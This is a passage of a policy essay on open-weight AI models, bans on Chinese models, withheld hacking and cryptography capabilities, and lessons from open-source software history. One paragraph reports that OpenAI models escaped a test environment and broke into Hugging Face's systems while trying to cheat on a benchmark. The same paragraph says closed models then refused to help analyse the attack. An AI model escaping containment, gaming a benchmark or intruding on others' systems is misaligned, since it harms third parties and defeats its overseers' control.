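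These bans could affect private business too. Suppose a software company saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese model and makes a 30 per cent profit on its sales to federal agencies. If those sales exceed about $6.7 million a year, losing them would cost the company more than giving up the model. It could also maintain a separate version for the government, if that costs less than the $2 million it saves.

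The House committees' report of 20 November goes beyond federal purchases. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists several of its 12 recommendations:

- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.
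- Start an American open-weight initiative.

The announcement of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the investigation also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The answer matters because barring Chinese models before building American replacements would weaken the check on monopoly until those replacements were available. Funding the replacements alongside the ban could leave the check intact.

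Congress has been slow to act on similar advice. An earlier report by the select committee, described in Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*, recommended in April 2025 that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a softer bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

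In early December, federal law still let American companies download, adapt and host Chinese open-weight models, and Congress had not finished the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared a Senate committee. Section 1651 is in the Senate version. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to keep open-weight models available because they lower costs across many industries.

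### Do such rules protect incumbents?

Opponents of regulation often argue that it entrenches the leading companies. A safety report costs a small developer about as much as it costs a large one, and duties that require control of the model burden only developers who publish their weights. With fewer open models on the market, closed developers could charge more, so they would have a reason to ask for such rules in the name of safety.

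The lobbying record only partly supports this. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though only Meta was then a major publisher of open-weight models. Anthropic got some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it also endorsed SB 53.

In July 2026, Nvidia and dozens of other companies published their open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend but Anthropic did not. DoorDash signed while the House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models. The signatories also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask lawmakers to deal with unlawful extraction separately. Signing did not commit any company to publish anything, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would do if open models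 threatened their profits.

MacCarthy gives much of the credit for the August exemption to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. So opponents of restrictions had the clearest lobbying success of 2026, and some of them profit when more people run open models. Financial interests evidently play a part on both sides, but they don't determine which side is right.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a more direct case against open weights in a personal newsletter. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Open weights do limit what frontier developers can charge, which reduces the profit that pays for the next training run. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed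 models. If Ball is right about investment, open weights slow the leader down, which might be seen as a benefit by someone who fears one developer having exclusive capabilities.

A different request better supports the worry about incumbents. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), the leading laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate on security threats such as distillation without being sued for collusion. Joint defences would make it harder for followers to get around one company's safeguards by switching to another's model.

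The institute proposes that, in exchange for the safe harbour, laboratories be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would give customers a dependable American alternative and help keep prices down. It would do less to stop one laboratory from being the only one with a given capability, because the models that would break a dangerous monopoly are also the most likely to fail the evaluations.

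### The argument from irrevocable release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. This is a good argument for testing before release. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause $10 million of harm a month. The expected harm is $500,000 if the model is closed and its developer fixes the flaw after a month, but $12 million if the model is open and copies stay in use for two years. An extra month of testing that halves the chance of a flaw is therefore worth $250,000 for the closed model and $6 million for the open one. On these numbers, it would be a mistake to exempt open models from testing, because they benefit from it most.

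Developers can test what an open model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is not very convincing, because a closed developer can at least refuse to offer fine-tuning and ban accounts.

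The argument is much weaker support for a ban, because closed models can also cause harm and open ones can help repair it. Axios reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open models on its own machines.

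### Enforcing a ban after publication

Copying weights is easy. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes in just over three hours. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would therefore stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law.

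They are largely right about different users. Most American businesses depend on a host to run the largest models, and no big host would openly defy a ban. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban would not affect a foreign government with its own chips, a criminal with a small model on a gaming computer, or a criminal who rented machines abroad.

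Derivatives would be harder to police. As the House Homeland Security Committee points out, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. An AI bill of materials would help when suppliers are honest, but a company can leave its base model unmentioned, as Anysphere at first did with Composer 2.

A US ban on Chinese models would remove much of the check on market power inside the United States, but would do little to stop foreign states from using those models. In the earlier price example, the leader can charge at most $2.50 an answer when it competes with an open model whose answers are worth $8. If the best remaining open model gave answers worth $7 at the same serving cost, the limit would rise to $3.50. Prices elsewhere need not change, because foreign hosts could keep serving the banned models.

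The table sets out how much each measure would weaken the check.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Models affected | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | All countries' | Small, unless regulators demand safeguards that survive publication |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | In force or starting in January 2027 | The largest, from any country | Small |
| Federal testing framework | Unpublished | Open models reportedly exempt | Slightly helpful |
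| Disclosure by users | Under discussion | Chinese | Small |
| Federal procurement bans | Bills before Congress | Chinese, with derivatives | Small to moderate |
| Commercial ban or liability for hosts | Discussed, not adopted | Chinese | Large in the United States |
| Duty to control every released copy | Not in force | All countries' | Would end lawful open release of covered models |

Milder measures could address some of the risks with less harm to competition. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release and set testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Customers could still use the models but would better understand the dangers.

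An American ban on publishing open weights would have a different effect from a ban on using Chinese ones. Another essay in Just Security argues that stopping American open-weight development would probably not slow China down and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Open models would still be a check on American companies abroad, but that would depend almost entirely on the Chinese government continuing to allow releases.

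## Release decisions for the most dangerous capabilities

Developers have the strongest reason to withhold a model when it can do something dangerous that no other model can. Open weights might therefore fail as a check exactly where an exclusive capability would matter most. The argument has four steps:

1. As models become more dangerous, closed developers and governments keep the best ones from the public.
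2. Open-weight developers hold back too, out of caution or because their governments require it.
3. The leader keeps using its best model internally.
4. The public lag stops measuring the real one, because outsiders can no longer see what the leader can do.

In 2026 closed developers restricted their best hacking models and used them before the public could. But open-weight developers held back very little, and open models twice reached a restricted level of hacking ability within about five months. The argument is strongest for code-breaking, where the leading companies have not said which weaknesses they found.

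### What closed developers withheld

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations. The company said the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

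The launch partners of the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. The website mythos.one lists more than 40 further organisations and $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to test the model against their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, but the company chose it because of the model's hacking ability.

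Later restrictions were narrower. In June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and reserved only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. OpenAI did something similar in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI still planned to release the model broadly, but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

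Developers have a commercial reason to withhold a dangerous skill rather than the whole model. According to a post on Willison's blog (2026), a developer earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Selling the model with safeguards avoids most of that loss. These restrictions also do little to increase market power, since customers still get nearly everything they would pay for. However, the withheld skills are the ones that could give someone an exclusive capability.

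The US government also withholds models, perhaps more often than the public knows. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no sources for these claims and does not identify the models. If the report is right, the June order against Fable 5 was the public part of a larger practice.

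### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

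The companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer, according to VandeHei, who adds that Google reported similar but lesser progress. None of the three had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause.

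Anthropic had been much more open about weaknesses that attackers could not use. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. At the end of November, the company announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it impractical.

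This is a sensible way to decide what to publish, but it leaves outsiders knowing least about the most dangerous abilities. AISI can compare open and closed models on a simulated network because it knows what the task is. Only a small group knows which cryptographic weaknesses the companies found, so nobody else can check whether Kimi K3.1 Pro could find them too. Open models could lag on this ability by anything from a few months to several years.

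At least two companies made the discoveries independently, so no single company had a monopoly on them. But both are American and reported promptly to the same government, which may have been the only government to know for months. That is closer to a state holding an exclusive capability than anything in the hacking tests.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot provides the best evidence on whether open-weight developers withhold dangerous capabilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the problems the model practised on. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

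The company then compared versions trained with and without this material on a test it had built. Each task gives the model the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the score of a rival open model.

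| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, before removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 per cent to 19. But it took away only a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and DeepSeek's model scored higher than the version Moonshot published, so the removal kept very little from attackers. Moonshot presumably still has the stronger version, which means even an open-weight developer can have a better model than the one it publishes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so another well-funded group could take Kimi K3's weights and do similar training without removing anything.

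This result suggests that developers will find it hard to withhold hacking ability without also withholding programming ability. If hacking skill comes largely from learning to program, an open-weight developer that releases a model to compete on programming will release most of that skill too. It could instead keep the whole model closed, but then it would lose the customers it hoped to win.

Z.ai has shown less caution. It tried to extract hacking skills from Claude before it published GLM-5.3, and China's mild export rules are unlikely to make it more careful.

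Moonshot also justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. This principle is reasonable while closed developers keep releasing their models. If they stopped, a developer that followed it strictly would never publish anything stronger than the last public closed models. Open-weight models would then stop improving at hacking while the leader's secret ability grew.

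### Estimating the real lag

For people who depend on published weights, the real lag is the lag between public releases plus the time the leader uses a model before releasing it. The open developer's own testing time does not reduce this lag, because these people cannot use an open model until its weights are published.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the frontier by four months using its lenient method and six using its stricter one. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests.

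Evidence on the leader's delay is thin:

- OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That implies a delay of two to nine months, depending on which of two versions Amodei meant.
- Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The selected partners got the model six weeks later. The public had to wait 15 weeks for Fable 5, a newer model of the same class.

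These delays are measured from different starting points. The delays for GPT-4 and Sonnet start when the main training ended, and a model usually needs more training and testing before it is much use to anyone. The Mythos dates are better evidence because they start with internal use, though the early version may have been weaker than the final one. The table adds each delay to each estimate of the public lag.

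| Public lag | Six-week delay | 15-week delay | Seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, lenient) | 5.5 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, strict) | 7.5 months | 9.5 months | 13 months |
| 9 months (private tests) | 10.5 months | 12.5 months | 16 months |

The best single guess for the lag in general ability is probably eight or nine months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an eight-month lag means the leader can handle tasks nearly five times as long.

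For hacking, the lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured in one case. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview in late February, and Lambert dates the release of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that many people consider comparable, to August. The lag was therefore about six months, though outsiders could see only about four months of it.

It is unclear whether the delay before release is growing. The three cases show no sign of it, and the commercial cost of waiting is high. But *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose model can speed up research has a strong incentive to guard that advantage, and may never release some of its systems. If the leader's advantage compounds, even a constant delay would hide a growing difference in ability. The delay also can't be added to the public lag for a model that the leader never releases, because that delay has no end.

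### Restricted levels that open models reached

The best reason to doubt the whole argument is that restricting a model has not kept others from matching it for long. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview within about five months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in about the same time. Withholding a model from the public slowed open-weight developers little, if at all.

These are only two cases, and both involve a skill that improves as models get better at programming. Open-weight developers could also learn from similar closed models that were publicly available. By early December, their models had not matched OpenAI's newest ones at hacking.

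Code-breaking may follow the same pattern, because the ability seems to come from general mathematical skill. Mythos Preview, a general model, found the attacks on HAWK and AES. An open-weight model good enough at mathematics will presumably find some of the same weaknesses, whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI publish their findings. The companies appear to expect something like this, since they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

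### Checking power while spreading danger

An open-weight model that could protect people from a hacking monopolist would have to be very good at finding flaws in software. Anyone could download it, and attackers could usually use the same skill to find flaws to exploit. Closed developers try to separate defensive from offensive use by checking who their customers are, but nobody can do that with published weights.

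A long lag makes the dilemma worse in one respect, because an open-weight model that arrives eight months late may still be useful to criminals but too old for a government, which needs a nearly up-to-date model to defend itself against the leader. Criminals can do well with an old model because they choose the weakest targets, as the attacks on South Korean banks showed. Shortening the lag would help the government, but it would also give everyone else less time to fix their systems before criminals got the same model.

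Whether an earlier release is worth it depends on how likely the leader is to abuse its position. Suppose that publishing a model six months sooner would let criminals do an extra $6 billion of damage, and that a leader's abuse of an exclusive capability would cost the world $1 trillion. The earlier release is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that abuse by more than 0.6 percentage points. People who distrust the leading companies and the US government will believe this more readily than people who trust them. There is no good way to measure the chance, which is probably why the two sides rarely persuade each other.

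### Lambert's reassessment

In early October 2026, Lambert, who argues for open models, tried to settle part of this question with evidence. Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little seemed to have changed. In Lambert's view, releasing Mythos would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks rather than caused a sudden disaster.

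People called the following weeks "Black October", as developers disclosed one critical flaw after another in widely used software and thieves stole billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier claim but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word for what is coming, which is an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gives more credit to safety researchers who had described a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

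Lambert still has some confidence for two reasons. First, finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Second, many of October's disclosures came with fixes, so a wave of newly discovered flaws can be a sign that defenders are succeeding.

Both points are fair, but the comparison with April has a serious weakness because Anthropic's partners had already spent about four months using Mythos Preview to find flaws in critical software when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A quiet month after that release shows at most that an open model of this strength was tolerable once defenders had a head start. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers and defenders would have gained access on the same day. One month is also a short test, since victims often discover a break-in long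 after it happens.

### Using the lag to prepare

If open models will reach the leader's level anyway, the months before they do are valuable to defenders. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June, intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the timeline for AI-powered attacks was months, not years, and urged organisations to use AI for defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

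The value of a head start depends on how long repairs take. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox and deliver the new version within weeks, so a five-month lag is ample. Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If they made their discoveries in August 2026 (an assumed date) and open models were eight months behind, an open model could find the same weaknesses in April 2027. Even Anthropic and OpenAI would have barely finished by then, and most banks and hospitals probably would not have.

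The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI became good at code-breaking at the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its old cryptographic methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). If researchers publicly attack the proposed replacements now, they can rule out bad ones before anyone depends on them. This is a good argument for publishing attacks on methods that nobody uses yet, such as HAWK, but a much weaker one for publishing attacks on methods that protect bank transfers today.

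### Between release and secrecy

Developers and governments can share a dangerous model without publishing it. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which seems to have given defenders real help. But the project is a weak check on power, because Anthropic chose the partners and could drop them. Most of the launch partners were large American companies. Such access also depends on the US government, as the European Union's cybersecurity agency found in June when it lost the access Anthropic had offered it.

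Giving several governments access would spread the power more widely, provided that none of them could cut off the others. To prevent that, each would probably need its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. More copies would increase the risk of theft. If each government had a 3 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft among five governments would be 14 per cent. The arrangement would also not help countries outside the group, which might reasonably see five governments with an exclusive capability as little better than one.

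A developer could instead shorten the period when only it can use a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and respond to AI, and argues that releasing models broadly reduces the concentration of power. Selling access early, with safeguards, would bring some of these benefits without giving criminals the weights. It would also show everyone, including open-weight developers, what the model can do. But the developer could still withdraw the model, and only its staff would have a version without safeguards.

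## The historical record of open-source software

Open-weight models have been serious competitors for only about three years, but open-source software has competed with proprietary products since the 1990s. It has broken several monopolies on particular kinds of program, but it has been much less effective at stopping one company from controlling how people get those programs, where the programs run or who collects the data.

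### Linux and Apache against Microsoft

In August 1998 a Microsoft employee wrote a confidential memo on open-source software, and the programmer Eric Raymond published a leaked copy at Halloween. The memo, Valloppillil's *Halloween Document I* (1998), calls open source a direct threat to Microsoft's revenue, particularly on servers, the computers that deliver websites, email and files to other computers. The main threats were Linux, a free operating system, and Apache, a free program that sends web pages to visitors' browsers.

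Valloppillil thought Windows was much safer on the desktop. A server usually does one well-defined job, and a professional looks after it. An organisation can replace its mail server without the staff noticing. A desktop computer has to run many different programs for people who mostly don't want to think about how it works.

Both judgements have held up well. Netcraft's *November 2005 Web Server Survey* (2005) found that Apache ran 69 per cent of active websites and Microsoft's software ran 24 per cent. Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) found Microsoft's software on only 5.7 per cent of web-facing computers, Apache on 18.8 per cent and nginx, another open-source program, on 43.9 per cent. The 2005 figures count sites and the 2026 figures count computers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but W3Techs (2026) also gives Microsoft just 3.1 per cent of websites.

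On the desktop, Fortune (2015) reported that Windows ran on nine in ten computers. Its share was still two thirds in December 2025, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 market share unexpectedly slips below 52%*. *Usage share of operating systems* puts desktop Linux at about 4 per cent. These estimates are not very reliable. Windows Latest (2026) reports that the research firm StatCounter had to correct a June 2026 figure that seemed to show Windows losing 20 percentage points to Linux.

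Many people needed programs that ran only on Windows, but Microsoft's server software had no such advantage. Apache used HTTP, a simple public protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data), so it worked with everyone's browser. In his memo, Valloppillil proposed adding Microsoft's own features to such protocols, writing that by doing so "we can deny OSS projects entry into the market".

Where buyers could switch, they saved substantial amounts of money. At the time of the memo, Windows NT Server alone retailed for $800, while a start-up called Cobalt planned to sell a Linux server, hardware included, for about $1,000.

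Cloudflare, rather than Microsoft or a maker of free software, now has the largest share of active websites. It relays other people's sites through its own worldwide network, and handles 23.5 per cent of active sites and 28.3 per cent of the million busiest. A site's owner can replace Apache with nginx for free but cannot copy Cloudflare's data centres.

### Firefox, then Chrome

Netscape published the code of its web browser in 1998, when it was losing to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Valloppillil predicted that the resulting project, Mozilla, would keep falling behind, and for several years it did. Microsoft had over 90 per cent of the market by the early 2000s and released no major new version of Internet Explorer between 2001 and 2006. It resumed major releases after Mozilla launched Firefox in 2004 and began taking users from Internet Explorer. By 2009 Internet Explorer's share of desktop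 use had fallen to 65 per cent, according to Statista.

Google launched Chrome in 2008 and publishes most of its code as a project called Chromium. Chrome overtook Firefox on desktops in 2011 and Internet Explorer in 2012. In the third quarter of 2026 it carried 68.6 per cent of human web traffic, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Firefox had 3.7 per cent, by the same site's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Microsoft's current browser, Edge, also uses Chromium, and its 6.9 per cent brings the share of these two browsers to about three quarters. (On iPhones, both have generally had to use Apple's browser engine instead.)

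Open code helped to end Microsoft's dominance of browsers, and Google then became dominant with Chrome, whose code is mostly open. Anyone may copy and change that open code, called Chromium, and several small companies do. But a browser needs constant security fixes, and a company that stopped taking Google's would have to write its own. Google also provides most of Mozilla's revenue in return for being the default search engine in Firefox, so the main independent alternative depends on its largest competitor.

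### Android

Google publishes the code of its Android operating system, and any phone maker may use it for free. About 80 per cent of smart mobile devices ran Android when the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) announced that Google had used the system illegally to protect its search engine.

Android's published code covers a phone's basic features but not Google's own apps, such as the Play Store. Phone makers told the European Commission that they needed the Play Store, which accounted for over 90 per cent of app downloads on Android. To get it, they had to install Google Search and Chrome and promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved. Google also paid some large manufacturers and network operators not to install any rival search app.

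The promise not to sell unapproved versions took away most of the freedom that the open code offered. Amazon had made its own version of Android, Fire OS, and the Commission found that Google's conditions had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with it. A manufacturer that tried Fire OS on one model would have lost the Play Store on all the others.

The Commission also compared phones with different search apps installed. In 2016, Google handled over 95 per cent of searches on Android devices, which came with its search app, but less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who buy Windows phones may like Microsoft more than most, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

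The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 a lower EU court rejected part of the case about the payments and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal in *Google Android* (2026) on 2 July 2026, some 15 years after the conduct began and too late to stop the contracts from having their intended effect.

Huawei's experience shows how useful Android's open code is without Google's apps. In 2019, US trade restrictions cut off the company's access to the apps. It kept using the open code and went on selling phones in China, where people hardly use Google's apps. Its sales elsewhere collapsed, although the United States also restricted its supply of chips soon afterwards.

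Since 2026, the Android Open Source Project has published its code only in the second and fourth quarters. Android Authority reports that Google used to publish four times a year, and that the company says the change simplifies development and does not alter its commitment to the project. Someone building on the public code may now wait about six months for an improvement that Google already has. Open-weight models lag the frontier by a similar amount, but in Android's case the leader sets the delay.

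### Databases and the cloud

Open-source licences let large companies sell programs that others developed. In 2015 Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch, an open-source search program whose developer, Elastic, sold its own services. In *Amazon*, a January 2021 post, Elastic accused Amazon of misusing its trademark and confusing customers. Elastic changed the program's licence to stop others from selling it as a service "without collaborating with us". Hall (2021) suspected that Amazon's conduct mattered less than Elastic claimed, and described the change as typical of companies built on open-source software.

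Amazon forked the last open version of Elasticsearch, meaning it took the code and developed it separately. The resulting project, OpenSearch, dates from April 2021 (Willison, 2024, *Elasticsearch is open source, again*). Three other companies changed their licences for similar reasons.

| Software | Licence change | Response | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018 | Amazon sold a compatible database of its own from January 2019 | MongoDB kept its new licence |
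| Elasticsearch | January 2021 | OpenSearch, a fork led by Amazon | Elastic added an open licence in August 2024 |
| HashiCorp's Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | August 2023 | OpenTofu, a fork at the Linux Foundation | IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis, a fast data store | March 2024 | Valkey, a fork at the Linux Foundation | Redis added an open licence in May 2025 |

MongoDB, Elastic and Redis all adopted a licence that requires anyone who sells their software as a service to publish the code that runs the service. No large cloud company is likely to agree to that. According to OSNews, Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, complained that most of the program's commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a replacement for Redis whose backers include Amazon, Google and Oracle. Brockmeier (2024) counted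 at least four replacements for Redis.

Users fared fairly well in these disputes. They could move to a fork without rewriting much of their own software, and two of the four developers later returned to an open licence. But some of the world's largest cloud companies backed the forks of Elasticsearch and Redis, so users escaped the developers' new terms by relying on Amazon and its peers. Moonshot and Meta seem to have learned from this, since their newest licences restrict large hosts from the start.

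Valloppillil wrote in 1998 that companies that funded open-source work might eventually turn to proprietary additions to earn a return on their investment.

### Where the profit went

Making one part of a product free does not help customers much if another part has only one good supplier. Suppose a company will pay up to $100 a month for a working database, and running one costs $30. If the software is proprietary and many hosts compete, the developer can charge up to $70 for it. If the software is free but there is only one good host, that host can charge up to $100 and keep the $70 itself, so the customer saves money only when there is competition in both software and hosting.

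Some companies support open code for this reason. Valloppillil thought IBM was backing Apache to turn the web server into a commodity, so that IBM could earn money on the more specialised software around it. Google did much the same with Android, giving away the operating system and earning money from searches.

Control also moved to data. The European Commission found that keeping rival search engines off phones denied them searches and location data they could have used to improve. A rival that copied all of Android's public code would still lack this data.

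For open-weight models, hosting looks competitive so far, but advanced chips and feedback from users are in far fewer hands.

### What the $8.8 trillion measures

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou made the best-known estimate of what open-source software is worth in *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper from January 2024. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes their remark that the value of a free product is "inherently difficult to assess". They calculated it in two ways:

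1. They estimated what it would cost to write all widely used open-source software again, once. As Tidelift explains, they based this on the amount of code. The answer was $4.15 billion.
2. They estimated what it would cost if every company that uses a program had to write its own version. For this they needed to know who uses what, which they worked out partly from data on the software behind websites. The answer was $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

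They also found that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, according to The Stack. The larger estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* puts it between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion.

The second calculation, $8.8 trillion, assumes that each company would write its own replacement for the open-source software it uses. If Apache did not exist, most companies would buy a web server from Microsoft or share the cost of writing one. The estimate is therefore probably far more than open source saves its users.

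Even a perfect estimate of value to users would not measure limits on power. A manufacturer that uses Android saves the cost of writing an operating system, and that saving is the same whether or not Google's contracts restrict what else the manufacturer may sell. If a company gets 30 per cent off a proprietary database by threatening to move to a free one, the free database has limited the seller's power but adds nothing to the estimate, because the company never uses it. Nagle's later study with Yue comes closer to measuring power, since it compares what buyers of AI paid with what they could have paid.

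### Encryption and the limits of the comparison

Nearly all this history concerns market power. The closest software has come to a fight over an exclusive capability was over strong encryption, which the US government tried to keep from foreigners by controlling its export as if it were a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls. Free code had made them look futile, though American companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad had also lobbied for the change.

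This history is encouraging for anyone who hopes open weights will have the same effect. But an open-weight model near the frontier costs about $200 million to train and may be out of date within months, whereas one programmer could write PGP, which stayed useful for years.

Apache's origins show another difference. In early 1995, the most popular web server was a program from the University of Illinois whose development had stalled. Eight people began combining the fixes that website managers had written for themselves. Less than a year later, their version, Apache, was the most widely used web server. By 1998 it had about 19 core developers and hundreds of occasional contributors.

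Nobody could revive an abandoned AI model the way programmers can revive abandoned open-source software. A correction to one part of a program usually doesn't affect the others, so the work of hundreds of people adds up. But training can change all of a model's weights at once, and when people merge separately trained versions, the improvements often interfere with each other.

The costs differ greatly too. Rewriting all widely used open-source software would cost about as much as training 21 frontier open-weight models, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' first estimate of the rewriting cost. That estimate leaves out decades of expensive maintenance, but old code keeps much more of its usefulness than an old model does.

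HTTP also changed slowly, so once a free web server worked well, it stayed good enough with modest upkeep. An open-weight model, by contrast, can match the leader's current model and fall behind again after the next release.

People can also inspect code in a way they cannot yet inspect weights. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins on a test computer were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor hidden in XZ, a compression program found on most Linux systems. The discovery took some luck, since nobody had spotted the backdoor by reading the code. But once Freund found it, other programmers could work out what it did and remove it. Testers may find a hidden behaviour in a model's weights, but they have no comparable way to be sure they have removed it.

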